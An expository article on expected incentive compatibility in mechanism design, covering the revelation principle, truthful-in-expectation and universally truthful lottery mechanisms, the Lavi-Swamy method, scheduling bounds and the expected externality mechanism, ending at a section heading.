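# Expected incentive compatibility: truthful reporting when agents are uncertain about outcomes

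## What it means for honesty to pay on average

Mechanism design is the part of game theory that studies how to make group decisions when people hold private information. An auctioneer does not know what each bidder would pay, a government considering a bridge does not know what the bridge is worth to each town, and an election official sees ballots rather than preferences. They have to ask, and the people who answer know that their answers will affect the result. A decision rule is incentive compatible if nobody can do better by answering falsely. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced this idea in 1972, and it became central to later theory.

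"Do better" can mean two things when people are unsure how things will turn out. The stronger meaning is that honesty never leaves a person worse off than a lie would have, whatever the others say. The weaker meaning is that honesty does at least as well on average, even if a lie would sometimes have done better. Expected incentive compatibility is a general term for the weaker meaning, and its two best-known forms average over different things. A rule is truthful in expectation if the average is over the rule's own random draws, and Bayesian incentive compatible if the average is over what the other people may report. The average can also be over facts that nobody knows yet, such as how good the options will turn out to be.

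### Mechanisms, types and reports

An agent's type is their private information, and their report is what they tell the designer about it, true or false. A mechanism is a rule that turns the agents' reports into an outcome and sometimes payments. In a single-item auction, a bidder's type may be just how much the item is worth to them. It can also include information that matters to other bidders, as in an example from Conitzer's chapter *Mechanism Design* where one bidder privately knows that the painting for sale is a forgery. Values are called private if each agent's utility from an outcome depends only on their own type, and interdependent if it also depends on other agents' types.

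Agents in this theory rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, which is the sum of each possible result's utility multiplied by its probability. A coin toss between a utility of 4 and a utility of −2 therefore ranks equally with a certain utility of 1. When agents pay money, their utility in the usual model is the value of the outcome minus the payment.

In the second-price auction, which William Vickrey proposed in 1961, bidding honestly is optimal whatever the other bidders do, not just on average. The highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay if they do. Suppose a bidder values the item at 10. If the highest rival bid is 7, an honest bid of 10 wins at a price of 7, for a gain of 3. Any other bid above 7 has the same result, and any bid below 7 loses the auction and forgoes the gain. If the highest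 rival bid is 12, the honest bidder loses and gets nothing, while a bid high enough to win would cost 12 and leave a loss of 2. Nisan proves the general case along these lines in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*.

In a first-price auction, by contrast, the winner pays their own bid. A bidder who values the item at 10 and wins with a bid of 10 gains nothing. The bidder does better by bidding less than 10, and how much less depends on what they expect rivals to bid.

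### Why it is enough to study truthful reporting

Few real procedures ask people for their types. Bidders call out prices, voters rank candidates, and traders post offers. The revelation principle lets theorists study direct mechanisms, in which agents simply report their types, instead of searching through every conceivable procedure. Suppose that in an equilibrium of some procedure, an agent of type t sends the message m(t). The designer can replace this procedure with a direct mechanism in which the agent reports a type and a program sends the corresponding message into the old procedure. If the agent misreports their type as r, the program sends m(r) instead of m(t). The agent could already have sent m(r) in the old procedure but preferred m(t), so they gain nothing by misreporting in the new mechanism.

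In *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle* (2014), badger, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, applies this to an auction in which the winner pays their bid. Suppose everyone's equilibrium strategy is to bid 90 percent of their value. The matching direct mechanism gives the item to the bidder who reports the highest value and charges them 90 percent of what they reported. Bidders then have no reason to report less than their value, because the mechanism already makes the 10 percent reduction they would have made themselves.

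The construction preserves the sense in which the original equilibrium strategies were best. If m(t) was the best message whatever the others sent, honesty is a dominant strategy in the direct mechanism, and if m(t) was best only on average, given the agent's beliefs and given that the others follow their equilibrium strategies, then honesty is best on average under the same conditions. Conitzer proves the two versions separately, with nearly identical arguments. If the agents randomised in the original procedure, the direct mechanism may have to randomise for them. The principle can be used to prove limits, because if no truthful direct mechanism achieves a result, no auction format, bargaining protocol or voting procedure achieves it either, at least among agents who play the equilibrium in question.

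That last condition matters because a direct mechanism may have other equilibria besides the honest one. In the simplest construction in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026), two agents each have a type of 0 or 1, and the outcome is the pair of reports. Each agent gets 0 if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one lies. Honesty by both is an equilibrium, and so is lying by both. The designer gets her best payoff in the honest equilibrium and a lower one in all the others. Adding one extra message for each agent, with suitably chosen payoffs, leaves honesty as the only equilibrium, but no direct mechanism can do the same. Whitmeyer proves that the designer can restrict attention to truthful direct mechanisms without loss in every environment only if she assumes that agents will play the equilibrium she likes best.

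The principle also assumes that the designer knows the prior, the probability distribution from which types are drawn. A direct mechanism built from an equilibrium under one prior can give agents a reason to lie under another. Whitmeyer shows that the principle holds again if agents report the prior along with their types, subject to the same optimistic assumption about equilibria. Multiple equilibria are less of a problem when the designer can choose payments freely. With private values, independent types and a known prior, she can then come as close as she likes to any equilibrium payoff using a direct mechanism whose only equilibrium is truthful reporting.

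badger lists simpler reasons not to run direct mechanisms in practice: types may be too complex to communicate, and agents may worry about privacy or distrust an operator who might change the rules after seeing the reports. These problems do not affect the literature on expected incentive compatibility, which uses the principle as a tool of analysis.

### Which unknowns the average covers

An agent has true type t and submits a report r. The result depends on the list R of the other agents' reports, the mechanism's random draw d, if it has one, and the state of the world s, meaning facts outside the mechanism that affect how good the options are. The agent's utility, net of any payment, is U(r, R, d, s). A realisation is a complete combination of R, d and s. The honest report is r = t, and each requirement below compares it with every lie r ≠ t, for every type t. T is the list of the other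 agents' true types, so U(r, T, d, s) is the agent's utility when the others report honestly.

| Requirement | Inequality | Must hold for every | Averages over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant-strategy incentive compatible (no lottery) | U(t, R, s) ≥ U(r, R, s) | R, s | nothing |
| Universally truthful | U(t, R, d, s) ≥ U(r, R, d, s) | R, d, s | nothing |
| Truthful in expectation | E[U(t, R, d, s)] ≥ E[U(r, R, d, s)] | R, s | d |
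| Ex post incentive compatible | E[U(t, T, d, s)] ≥ E[U(r, T, d, s)] | T, s | d |
| Bayesian incentive compatible | E[U(t, T, d, s)] ≥ E[U(r, T, d, s)] | no unknown | T, d, s |

For lottery mechanisms, universal truthfulness implies truthfulness in expectation, which implies ex post incentive compatibility, which in turn implies Bayesian incentive compatibility. In the Bayesian case, the weights in the average come from the agent's own belief, which may depend on its type t.

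Many textbook definitions of incentive compatibility don't include a state s, and an author who adds one has to decide whether honesty must be optimal in each state or only on average. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2021), in *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design*, explicitly define both requirements. Their basic model has one buyer, who values an object at t, wins it with probability q(r, s) after reporting r, and pays p(r, s). The buyer's utility in state s is t·q(r, s) − p(r, s). Ex post incentive compatibility requires honesty to maximise this utility in each state separately. Interim incentive compatibility, another name for the Bayesian requirement, requires honesty to maximise only its average under the buyer's belief about s. The same model can accommodate other bidders because the state can include their types.

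The switch from R to T in the table matters only under interdependent values. With private values, the other agents' honest reports could be any list of types, so a condition that covers every T also covers every R, and ex post and dominant-strategy incentive compatibility coincide. With interdependent values, a bidder whose value for a painting depends on another bidder's expert appraisal can lose by being honest if the expert lies, because the auctioneer then awards and prices the painting using a false appraisal. Ex post incentive compatibility ensures that the bidder can't gain by lying, whatever the expert knows, as long as the expert reports honestly.

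*Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (Conitzer, 2009) describes a mechanism that illustrates the difference between the ex post and Bayesian rows. Several agents hold evidence on whether some event will occur. Each reports their evidence, the designer converts it into a probability p, and the agent receives 1 − (x − p)², where x is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. This payment is a proper scoring rule, so an agent maximises their expected payment when p matches the probability they believe. Honesty is therefore optimal for an agent who knows only their own evidence. Suppose this evidence alone supports a probability of 0.7, while everyone's evidence together supports 0.9. Judged by the pooled evidence, the honest report earns 0.87 on average, and a report that included the others' evidence would earn 0.91. An agent who learned what the others knew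 would want to claim it as their own, so the mechanism is Bayesian but not ex post incentive compatible. The ex post comparison here fixes what the other agents know but still averages over whether the event occurs.

These terms are used more loosely than the table suggests, especially for lottery mechanisms. Nisan describes computer scientists as usually taking a worst-case, non-Bayesian point of view, whereas economists mostly start from known distributions over private information. But worst-case analysis tends to cover only the other agents' reports, not the mechanism's own randomness. Conitzer's chapter calls a mechanism dominant-strategies incentive compatible if truth is optimal even for an agent who already knows what the others reported. For randomised mechanisms, it writes the inequality with an expectation over the outcome, which is truthfulness in expectation in the table's terms.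 *Truthful, Credible, and Optimal Auctions for Matroids via Blockchains and Commitments* (2025) similarly defines dominant-strategy incentive compatibility using each bidder's "expected utility", whatever the others bid, although its inequality has no expectation sign.

Both definitions are sound, but readers may wrongly take "dominant strategy" to mean that a lie can never benefit an agent. In some mechanisms that satisfy these definitions, an agent who could see the coin land before reporting might well prefer to lie. The phrase "in expectation" is also unclear until the author names the source of the uncertainty.

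### A private taste and a shared quality

The literature usually averages over two unknowns, the draw and the other agents' reports. An average over the state of the world works the same way, and a small example shows what it permits.

An agent's private taste favours option A over option B by 1. The options also differ in a quality that matters equally to everyone in the group. A's advantage over B in this quality, s, is equally likely to be 3 or −3, and nobody knows yet which it will be. The agent reports which option their taste favours, and the rule picks that option. There are no payments or lottery, and no other report affects the choice, so s is the only unknown.

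If quality favours A, the agent is better off with A by 1 + 3 = 4. If it favours B, the agent is worse off with A by 2, since 1 − 3 = −2. Honestly reporting "A" therefore gains the agent 1 on average compared with reporting "B", so the agent has no reason to lie when reporting. Half the time, however, the agent will find afterwards that lying would have gained 2. The rule therefore satisfies expected incentive compatibility, with the expectation taken over the shared quality, but fails any requirement that honesty be best in every state.

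Let p be the probability of the bad state, the one in which A is worse by 3. The average gain from honesty is then

4(1 − p) − 2p = 4 − 6p,

which is positive below p = 2/3, zero at that point and negative above it. At p = 0.8 the agent does better on average by reporting "B", although neither their taste nor the rule has changed. An agent whose taste favours B by 1 faces the mirror image and is honest only if p is at least 1/3. A designer who might meet either agent can count on honesty while p lies between 1/3 and 2/3, and on nothing outside that range.

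This range widens as tastes get stronger. If an agent's taste for one option is 3 or more, no quality difference in the example can outweigh it, and honesty is optimal in both states. If the tastes are only 0.1 in either direction, the range shrinks to roughly 0.483 to 0.517.

Reporting "B" at p = 0.8 is a lie, even though the agent wants B, because the designer asked about taste, which is all the agent privately knows. If the designer had asked which option the agent prefers all things considered, an honest answer would have been the agent's best choice on average at every p, because the agent would have done the averaging before answering. But the designer would have learned less about the agent's taste, and in some states the agent would still have regretted the answer.

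### From every realisation to every belief, and back

The example satisfies the weaker requirement under some beliefs but not others. A general result links the two requirements, and its proof involves no calculation.

If honesty does at least as well as any lie in every realisation, the gain from honesty is never negative. The weighted average of these gains is then never negative either, so honesty is optimal on average under any belief. badger uses this argument to show that dominant-strategy incentive compatibility implies Bayesian incentive compatibility.

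For the converse, suppose that some lie beats the truth in one realisation, and imagine an agent who is certain that this realisation will occur. That agent's average utility is just the utility in that realisation, so the lie is also better on average. Therefore, if honesty is optimal on average under every possible belief, including certainty, no such realisation can exist. Lopomo and colleagues prove this for their buyer and point to a related result in papers that John Ledyard published in 1978 and 1979. If the beliefs cover only the other agents' types and assume that those agents report honestly, optimality under every belief implies ex post incentive compatibility. Dominance under interdependent values requires beliefs that also allow for the other agents' lies.

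Ollár and Penta (2025), in *Incentive Compatibility and Belief Restrictions*, give each type a set of beliefs that the designer regards as possible, and require honesty to be optimal under every belief in the set. A set with one member gives the Bayesian requirement, the set of all beliefs gives the ex post one, and sets in between give intermediate requirements. An intermediate set might contain every belief under which the agent expects the other's type to be half their own. Enlarging the sets can only rule mechanisms out, because a mechanism that meets the requirement with the larger sets also meets it with the smaller ones.

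Lopomo and colleagues use a version of this scale with a single dial. The designer starts from a reference belief and allows the agent's actual belief to be any mixture that puts weight 1 − ε on the reference and weight ε on some other belief, however extreme. Honesty survives if its average gain under the reference belief is at least ε/(1 − ε) times the largest gain that a lie could bring in any state. In the taste-and-quality example the average gain at even odds is 1 and the largest temptation is 2, so the condition is

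1 ≥ 2ε/(1 − ε),

which holds as long as ε is no more than 1/3. At that limit the gloomiest belief the designer allows puts the bad state at exactly 2/3, the point where honesty stops paying.

Information that reaches agents before they report can also make incentive compatibility harder to satisfy. If an agent will first learn something about the other agents' types, honesty must be optimal for each thing the agent might learn. Averaging these conditions gives the original one, which does not imply them. *Information About Other Agents in Mechanism Design* (2024) likewise concludes that incentive compatibility becomes weakly harder to satisfy as agents learn more about one another. The same reasoning applies to the shared quality. If the agent with a taste of 1 for A learned the true quality difference first, they would lie whenever it favoured B.

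All of this concerns a fixed mechanism. A designer who can choose the mechanism to meet a goal has more freedom, because several outcomes may be acceptable and a mechanism that also collects reports about beliefs could choose among them based on those beliefs. Bergemann and Morris (2005), in *Robust mechanism design*, asked when a goal that is achievable under all possible beliefs is also achievable ex post. It is if the goal allows only one outcome for each list of types, or if utility is value minus payment and the designer can set payments freely. This can fail if the agents' payments have to sum to zero.

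## Averaging over the mechanism's own lottery

When the expectation is taken only over a lottery that the designer runs, agents don't need to form beliefs about the probabilities or each other's reports. The designer announces the probabilities, and truthfulness in expectation holds whatever the others report. Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg (2010), in *Optimal Auctions with Correlated Bidders are Easy*, point out that even when the seller uses a prior to design such an auction, the bidders don't have to know it. They do have to trust that the lottery runs as announced, and nobody may see the draw before reporting. The guarantee also covers only agents who maximise expected value, as *Truthful-in-Expectation Mechanisms for MMS Approximation* (2026) notes.

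### One lottery, worked through

An agent values an item at v, a number between 0 and 1. They report a number r in the same range, win the item with probability r, and pay r²/2 whether they win or not. Their average utility is

vr − r²/2 = v²/2 − (v − r)²/2.

Only the last term depends on the report. It is zero when r = v, and a misreport lowers the agent's expected utility by half the square of the error, so honesty is optimal. With v = 0.8, the agent gets 0.32 on average by reporting 0.8 and 0.275 by reporting 0.5.

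To run the lottery, the mechanism can draw a threshold uniformly between 0 and 1 and award the item if r is at least the threshold. Suppose the agent with v = 0.8 learns that the threshold is 0.5. The agent can still win by reporting 0.5, and pays 0.125 instead of 0.32. If the threshold is 0.9, an honest agent loses and still pays 0.32, while a report of 0.9 would win the item for 0.405. If this agent knew the threshold, they would always report exactly that number, because winning that way never costs more than 0.5. The mechanism is therefore not universally truthful, although it is truthful in expectation.

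The mechanism can fix this by using the random threshold as a price and selling the item at that price if r is at least as high. The agent still wins with probability r, and the average payment is still r²/2, the integral of the price from 0 to r. But as in the second-price auction, the report now affects only whether the agent buys, not the price, so honesty is optimal for every draw. At a price of 0.5, the agent with v = 0.8 buys and gains 0.3. At 0.9, they don't buy and pay nothing. Designers of much larger auctions use the same device. For example, the mechanism in *Improved Combinatorial Auctions with and without Samples* (2026) is truthful because each buyer faces posted prices that don't depend on her own report.

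In a halfway version, only a winner pays, and the price is r/2. The average payment is still r²/2, and an honest agent never pays more than the item is worth to them. But an agent who knew that the threshold was 0.5 would report 0.5 and pay 0.25 instead of 0.4, so this version isn't universally truthful either.

All three versions give the agent the same expected incentive to report truthfully, because expected utility depends only on the chance of winning and the expected payment. We can also view each version as a price list. In *Partial Verification as a Substitute for Money*, Ceppi, Kash and Frongillo (2019) recall the taxation principle, which treats a truthful mechanism as a set of priced options from which the agent picks a favourite. Here the agent chooses a chance of winning q at a price of q²/2. Increasing q slightly costs q per unit of added chance, so the agent increases it until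 q equals v.

### When a lottery has a universally truthful twin

With one agent, a designer can always replace the lottery with a random price in this way. With several bidders for one item, the random prices must also never produce two winners. The designer can ensure this for two bidders. Let x₁ and x₂ be their chances of winning at the current reports, so that x₁ + x₂ is at most 1. The designer draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1, and gives the item to bidder 1 if u is below x₁ and to bidder 2 if u is above 1 − x₂. These ranges never overlap. Truthfulness in expectation implies that a bidder's chance of winning never falls as their own report rises, so for each u, each bidder wins if their report is above a threshold, and honesty is optimal if a winner pays that threshold. This method doesn't extend to a third bidder because the first two already use both ends of the interval.

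Dobzinski, Fu and Kleinberg prove that every truthful-in-expectation mechanism for one item and two bidders has a universally truthful counterpart with the same allocation and payments. The same is true for any number of bidders if each has only two possible values. With three bidders and three possible values, however, they find a mechanism that has no such counterpart. The difference matters little for revenue. A deterministic auction can always earn at least three fifths as much as a given truthful-in-expectation one, and in their example of a gap, the best auctions of each kind differ by a factor of only 1.001. *On the Power of Randomization in Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Dobzinski and Dughmi, 2009) cites a result of Mehta and Vazirani that the two notions are equally powerful for digital goods, where the seller can make a copy for every bidder.

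There is good reason to prefer a universally truthful version where one exists, because it stays truthful even if agents learn the draw before reporting, and it can be easier to audit. *Verifiably Truthful Mechanisms* (2014), which studies where to place a public facility, shows how to verify universal truthfulness by checking each deterministic rule in the mixture separately. The paper leaves open whether truthfulness in expectation can be verified efficiently.

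### Fixing the lotteries in advance

The case for the weaker requirement comes mainly from problems too large to solve exactly. The usual way to make honesty optimal in such problems is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which generalises the second-price auction. It selects the outcome with the highest total reported value, known as welfare, and charges each agent the loss that their presence causes the others. An agent's utility is then their own true value for the outcome plus the others' reported values, minus an amount that their own report cannot change. Honest reporting therefore leads the mechanism to choose the outcome that maximises the agent's utility.

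In a combinatorial auction, where bidders have values for bundles of different items, finding the best allocation can take impractically long. A designer might instead use a fast algorithm that finds fairly good allocations, but then the argument for truthful reporting no longer holds. If the algorithm misses a better allocation, an agent may be able to get it selected by submitting a false report.

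The argument still works if the designer fixes a limited set of allocations, the range, before seeing any reports, and then finds the best member of that range exactly. A lie can only lead to another member of the range, and honesty already leads to the best one. Dobzinski and Dughmi let the range consist of lotteries over allocations and called such rules maximal in distributional range. The rule chooses the lottery D that maximises expected reported welfare, and agent i's expected utility is

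E_D[agent i's true value + the others' reported values] − h,

where h depends only on the others' reports. Honesty is optimal for the same reason as before, but only on average over D. Lotteries are useful here because a designer can blend them continuously, which often makes the best one easier to find than the best indivisible allocation. Dughmi, Roughgarden and Yan (2014), in *Optimal Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions and Combinatorial Public Projects via Convex Rounding*, call this the most general approach known for designing randomised truthful mechanisms.

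### The Lavi-Swamy method

Lavi and Swamy's *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanism Design via Linear Programming* gives a general way to build such a range. For example, suppose a seller has three items, A, B and C. The first bidder wants A and B together, the second B and C, and the third A and C. The seller knows which pair each bidder wants, but not that they value those pairs at 10, 9 and 8, respectively. Any two pairs share an item, so only one bidder can win.

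1. Solve the fractional problem. Pretend that bidders can receive fractions of their pairs, as long as the fractions of each item add up to no more than 1. The best solution gives everyone half a pair, for a welfare of 5 + 4.5 + 4 = 13.5. Then compute VCG payments. Without the first bidder, the others could have had 9 (the whole pair for the second bidder), and with the first bidder they get 8.5, so the first bidder owes 0.5. The second owes 1 and the third owes 0.5.

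2. Scale the solution down. The integrality gap is the largest possible ratio, over all values the bidders might have, between the best fractional welfare and the best welfare from whole allocations. Here it is 3/2, which occurs when all three values are equal. Dividing everything by 3/2 leaves each bidder with a third of a pair and payments of 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Since this shrinks every utility by the same factor, honesty remains optimal.

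3. Write the scaled solution as a lottery over whole allocations. Each bidder gets their full pair with probability 1/3, which is worth as much to them on average as a third of a pair. Expected welfare is 9, and the best possible is 10.

4. Collect the payments from winners only. The first bidder pays 1 if they win, the second 2 and the third 1. The averages are unchanged, and no honest bidder pays more than their pair is worth.

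Suppose the first bidder reports 20 instead of 10. The fractional solution now gives them the whole pair, so after scaling they win with probability 2/3, and otherwise nobody gets anything. Their average payment rises from 1/3 to 6, and their average utility falls from 3 to 2/3. But in at least a third of the draws, the honest report would lose and the exaggerated one would win at a price of 9. A bidder who knew that one of these draws was coming would gain 1 by exaggerating.

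In large auctions, step 3 is difficult because there are far too many allocations to list. Lavi and Swamy adapted a technique by Carr and Vempala that runs an approximation algorithm repeatedly to find a manageable list of allocations and their probabilities. For any valuations, the algorithm must find a whole allocation worth at least 1/α of the fractional optimum, where α is the scaling factor. Each bidder's expected share must also equal the scaled share exactly, because an uneven surplus could change bidders' incentives. In auctions, the designer can ensure this by withholding items from some of the allocations.

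The resulting mechanism guarantees 1/α of the best possible welfare on average. For combinatorial auctions of m different items with general valuations, the guarantee is on the order of 1/√m, which essentially matches the best that fast algorithms can do even with honest bidders. For auctions of identical items, it is one half. Lavi and Swamy report that other researchers later matched the 1/√m guarantee with universally truthful mechanisms. *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design* (2022) shows that deterministic dominant-strategy mechanisms with a practical amount of communication can't do substantially better than 1/m. For general valuations, then, the improvement comes from randomness, and designers can get it without weakening universal truthfulness to truthfulness in expectation.

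The original method is also slow because it relies on the ellipsoid method, a linear programming algorithm with good theoretical guarantees but poor practical speed. *Fast Convex Decomposition for Truthful Social Welfare Approximation* (Kraft, Fadaei and Bichler, 2014) replaces this step with a faster one that weakens the guarantee from 1/α to 1/(α(1 + ε)), where ε can be as small as the designer likes. *Towards More Practical Linear Programming-based Techniques for Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (2014) also speeds up the fractional stage, but the resulting mechanism is only approximately truthful in expectation.

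### A proof that the weaker requirement can do more

In a multi-unit auction, the seller has m identical items and each bidder has a value for every quantity. Writing down m takes only about log m digits, so computer scientists call a mechanism efficient if its running time is polynomial in log m and the number of bidders. Such a mechanism cannot check every way of splitting the items. *Mechanisms for Multi-Unit Auctions* (2014) later matched Lavi and Swamy's guarantee of half the best welfare with a deterministic truthful mechanism.

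Dobzinski and Dughmi improved on one half with a truthful-in-expectation mechanism that guarantees a fraction 1 − ε of the best welfare, for any ε the designer chooses, in time polynomial in 1/ε as well. In the basic version of their range, each lottery assigns one split of the items with a fixed probability of at least 1 − ε, and otherwise assigns nothing. The probability is higher for rounder splits, in which every quantity is divisible by a large power of two. The range includes a lottery for the best possible split, so the chance of selling nothing reduces expected welfare by at most a fraction ε of the best welfare.

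These probabilities limit the splits the mechanism has to check. If a split gives some bidder a quantity far from any point where their value has just grown by a small fixed percentage, the mechanism could round the quantities and lose very little value. The rounder split would take effect with a higher probability, which more than makes up for the loss. The best lottery must therefore involve quantities near those points, and there are few enough of them to check. To handle many bidders, the mechanism merges them in pairs, treats each pair as a single bidder, and repeats until two are left.

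This didn't prove that universally truthful mechanisms are weaker. Dobzinski and Dughmi note that researchers had often found universally truthful mechanisms that performed as well as earlier truthful-in-expectation ones. To prove a separation, they changed the auction to have two bidders and required the seller to sell either nothing or everything, with each bidder getting at least one item in a sale. The lottery mechanism still works after a small adjustment. But any universally truthful mechanism that guarantees a fixed fraction of the best welfare greater than one half needs communication that grows roughly in proportion to m, which is exponential in log m.

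A universally truthful mechanism is a mixture of deterministic truthful ones. Dobzinski and Dughmi construct a family of cases, each with a different best split that is worth almost twice as much as any other. If the mixture achieves more than half of the best value on average, one of its deterministic mechanisms must find the best split in more than half of these cases, so that mechanism's range must contain at least m/2 splits.

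An earlier theorem shows that a deterministic truthful mechanism that always sells everything, and has at least three possible outcomes, must exactly maximise a weighted version of welfare over its range. Doing this for m/2 splits takes at least m/2 bits of communication. Letting a deterministic mechanism sometimes sell nothing does not help, because truthfulness forces it to sell nothing whenever both bidders' values are low enough, and the proof uses only values that low. The lotteries avoid this problem because their chance of selling nothing depends on the split, not on the size of the values.

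The freedom to leave items unsold matters in ordinary multi-unit auctions too. *The Computational Complexity of Truthfulness in Combinatorial Auctions* (2012) shows that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, a computationally efficient rule that is maximal in distributional range and always sells every item can't guarantee more than about half of the best possible welfare, even with two bidders.

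The separation is computational, since the VCG mechanism solves the modified auction exactly given exponential time. Dobzinski and Dughmi describe this auction as "artificially restricted". The known gap is smaller in ordinary multi-unit auctions. Vöcking's *A universally-truthful approximation scheme for multi-unit auctions* (2019) achieves a 1 − ε fraction of the optimal welfare in polynomial time for each fixed ε. Dobzinski and Dughmi's result is still stronger because their running time is also polynomial in 1/ε.

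### Limits in combinatorial auctions

Many bidders have diminishing returns, meaning an extra item is worth less to them the more they already have. Economists call such valuations submodular. If bidders were honest, a fast algorithm could guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e (about 63 percent) of the best welfare. Dughmi, Roughgarden and Yan achieved the same guarantee with a truthful-in-expectation mechanism for a large subclass that includes coverage valuations. An advertiser has a coverage valuation if they value a set of advertisements by how many different people it reaches.

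Most algorithms first find the best fractional solution and then randomly round it to a whole allocation. The rounding usually spoils truthfulness because some false report would have produced a better lottery. Unlike Lavi and Swamy, Dughmi and colleagues search directly for the fractional solution whose rounded lottery has the highest expected welfare. Their rounding gives a bidder with a fractional share x of an item the whole item with probability 1 − e^(−x). For their subclass, this makes expected welfare a concave function of the shares, so any local maximum is also global and the search is feasible.

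This success does not extend to all submodular valuations. *Limitations of Randomized Mechanisms for Combinatorial Auctions* (Dughmi and Vondrák, 2011) proves that, for some constant γ > 0, no efficient truthful-in-expectation mechanism guarantees a fraction m^(−γ) of the best welfare, where m is the number of items, if it can learn about bidders only by asking what particular bundles are worth. Any guarantee shrinks towards zero as m grows, even though the 63 percent algorithm for honest bidders uses the same kind of questions. Allowing a small violation of truthfulness doesn't help. For universally truthful mechanisms, the known limit is tighter, at about 1/√m, and the best mechanisms of both kinds known at the time roughly achieved that.

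### Scheduling, where the two notions nearly tie

Another well-studied problem is scheduling a set of jobs on n machines. Each machine's owner privately knows how long the machine would take on each job, and the designer wants the last machine to finish as early as possible. A deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a schedule at most n times as long as the best one, and Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács proved that none can guarantee a better ratio. Randomization cuts this ratio roughly in half. Li (2026) proves in *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* that the best ratio for truthful-in-expectation mechanisms is exactly (n + 1)/2 when there are at least seven machines.

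The lower bound comes from a simple case. One job takes one unit of time on machine 1 and very long anywhere else. Each of the other n − 1 jobs takes one unit either on machine 1 or on a machine of its own, and very long elsewhere. The best schedule gives every machine one job and finishes in one unit. But a rule that looked at each job separately and treated the machines symmetrically would send each of the n − 1 jobs to machine 1 half the time, giving it an average load of

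1 + (n − 1)/2 = (n + 1)/2.

Looking at all the jobs together does not let a mechanism avoid this if it must be truthful in expectation. Li shows that from any such mechanisms with a fixed guarantee for every number of jobs, one can construct a limiting rule with the same guarantee whose probabilities for each job depend only on that job's processing times. To achieve the bound, Li correlates the assignments to keep too many jobs from landing on one machine at once. The owners' incentives stay the same as long as each job's separate probabilities and the expected payments do not change.

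Every universally truthful mechanism is also truthful in expectation, so the lower bound applies to both. *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (2026) and *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* (2026) prove the same bound. In *Universally truthful mechanisms for scheduling*, Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026) give a universally truthful mechanism with a ratio of n/2 plus a term that grows more slowly than n. When there are many machines, requiring truthfulness for every random draw therefore increases the ratio by only a very small fraction.

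## Averaging over what the other agents will report

When a mechanism runs a lottery, the designer announces the probabilities, but under Bayesian incentive compatibility they come from the agents' beliefs about one another. The designer therefore has to know what the agents believe, and the agents have to trust one another to tell the truth.

The classic reason for accepting these assumptions is that they allow a group to reach the decision with the highest total value while keeping all payments inside the group, which dominant-strategy mechanisms generally can't do. *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, 1979) showed that the assumptions make this possible. Kenneth Arrow independently constructed a similar mechanism, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007).

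### Why VCG payments leave money over

The VCG mechanism belongs to a wider family, named after Theodore Groves, in which agent i receives

(the others' reported value for the chosen outcome) − hᵢ,

where hᵢ may depend on the others' reports but not on agent i's own. All of these payments make honesty a dominant strategy, for the same reason that the VCG charges do. d’Aspremont and Gérard-Varet recall a theorem of Green and Laffont that the designer has no other option. If values can vary continuously, any payments that make honesty a dominant strategy under an efficient rule must have this form.

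Suppose two farmers are deciding whether to drain a shared field. Each farmer's value for the project, after paying their part of the cost, can be any number from −1 to 2. The efficient rule is to drain the field if the two values add up to more than 0. Let W be the total value under this rule. W is 4 if both farmers have a value of 2, and 1 if one has a value of 2 and the other −1. If both have a value of −1, they leave the field alone and W is 0.

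The two Groves payments add up to W − h₁ − h₂. To balance the budget, W would have to equal h₁ + h₂ for every pair of reports, where h₁ depends only on farmer 2's report and h₂ only on farmer 1's. Adding the two cases where the farmers agree (both 2, or both −1) would then give the same total as adding the two cases where they differ, because the same four h terms appear in both sums. But this would require

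4 + 0 = 1 + 1,

so no choice of h₁ and h₂ works.

Under the usual VCG charges, a farmer who reports 2 when the other reports −1 pays 1, because the project would not go ahead without them and it leaves the other farmer worse off by 1. Giving this money to the other farmer would create a reason to misreport. A farmer with a value of 2 who expected the other to report 2 as well could then report −1, still get the project, and collect 1. Throwing the money away keeps truthful reporting a dominant strategy but wastes some of the group's gain from a good decision. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the same dilemma for public projects in general.

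The problem is less serious in large groups. Hellwig (2021), in *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences*, studies a public good whose value to each person depends partly on a common shock, and proves that the VCG surplus converges to zero in probability as the number of participants grows.

### The expected externality mechanism

d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's solution is to pay agents for the average effect of their reports on the others, instead of the actual effect. Suppose the agents' types are independent and everyone knows the prior. Let gᵢ(r) be the total value that the other agents can expect from the outcome if agent i reports r and they report honestly. With n agents, agent i receives

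gᵢ(rᵢ) − (1/(n − 1)) × (the sum of gⱼ(rⱼ) over all the other agents j).

The first term is the expected externality that gives the mechanism its name. Adding it to the agent's own expected value for the outcome gives the expected total value for the whole group. When everyone is honest, the rule chooses the outcome with the highest total value, so a lie can't raise this sum. The second term doesn't depend on agent i's report, so it doesn't affect their incentives. The payments sum to zero because each agent j receives gⱼ and the other n − 1 agents pay equal shares of it.

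Averaging allows the budget to balance. A Groves payment to one agent depends on everyone's reports, so agents who had to fund it could lie to pay less. The expected externality payment to agent j depends only on j's own report, so the other agents can fund it without influencing its size.

The proof requires that an agent's beliefs about the others don't depend on the agent's own type. d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call this condition "very restrictive" and show that a weaker one is enough when there are finitely many types. d'Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet, in *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*, later found a condition more general than all the earlier ones. Hellwig extends the mechanism to agents whose values are correlated because they depend on the same shock.

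### The two farmers again

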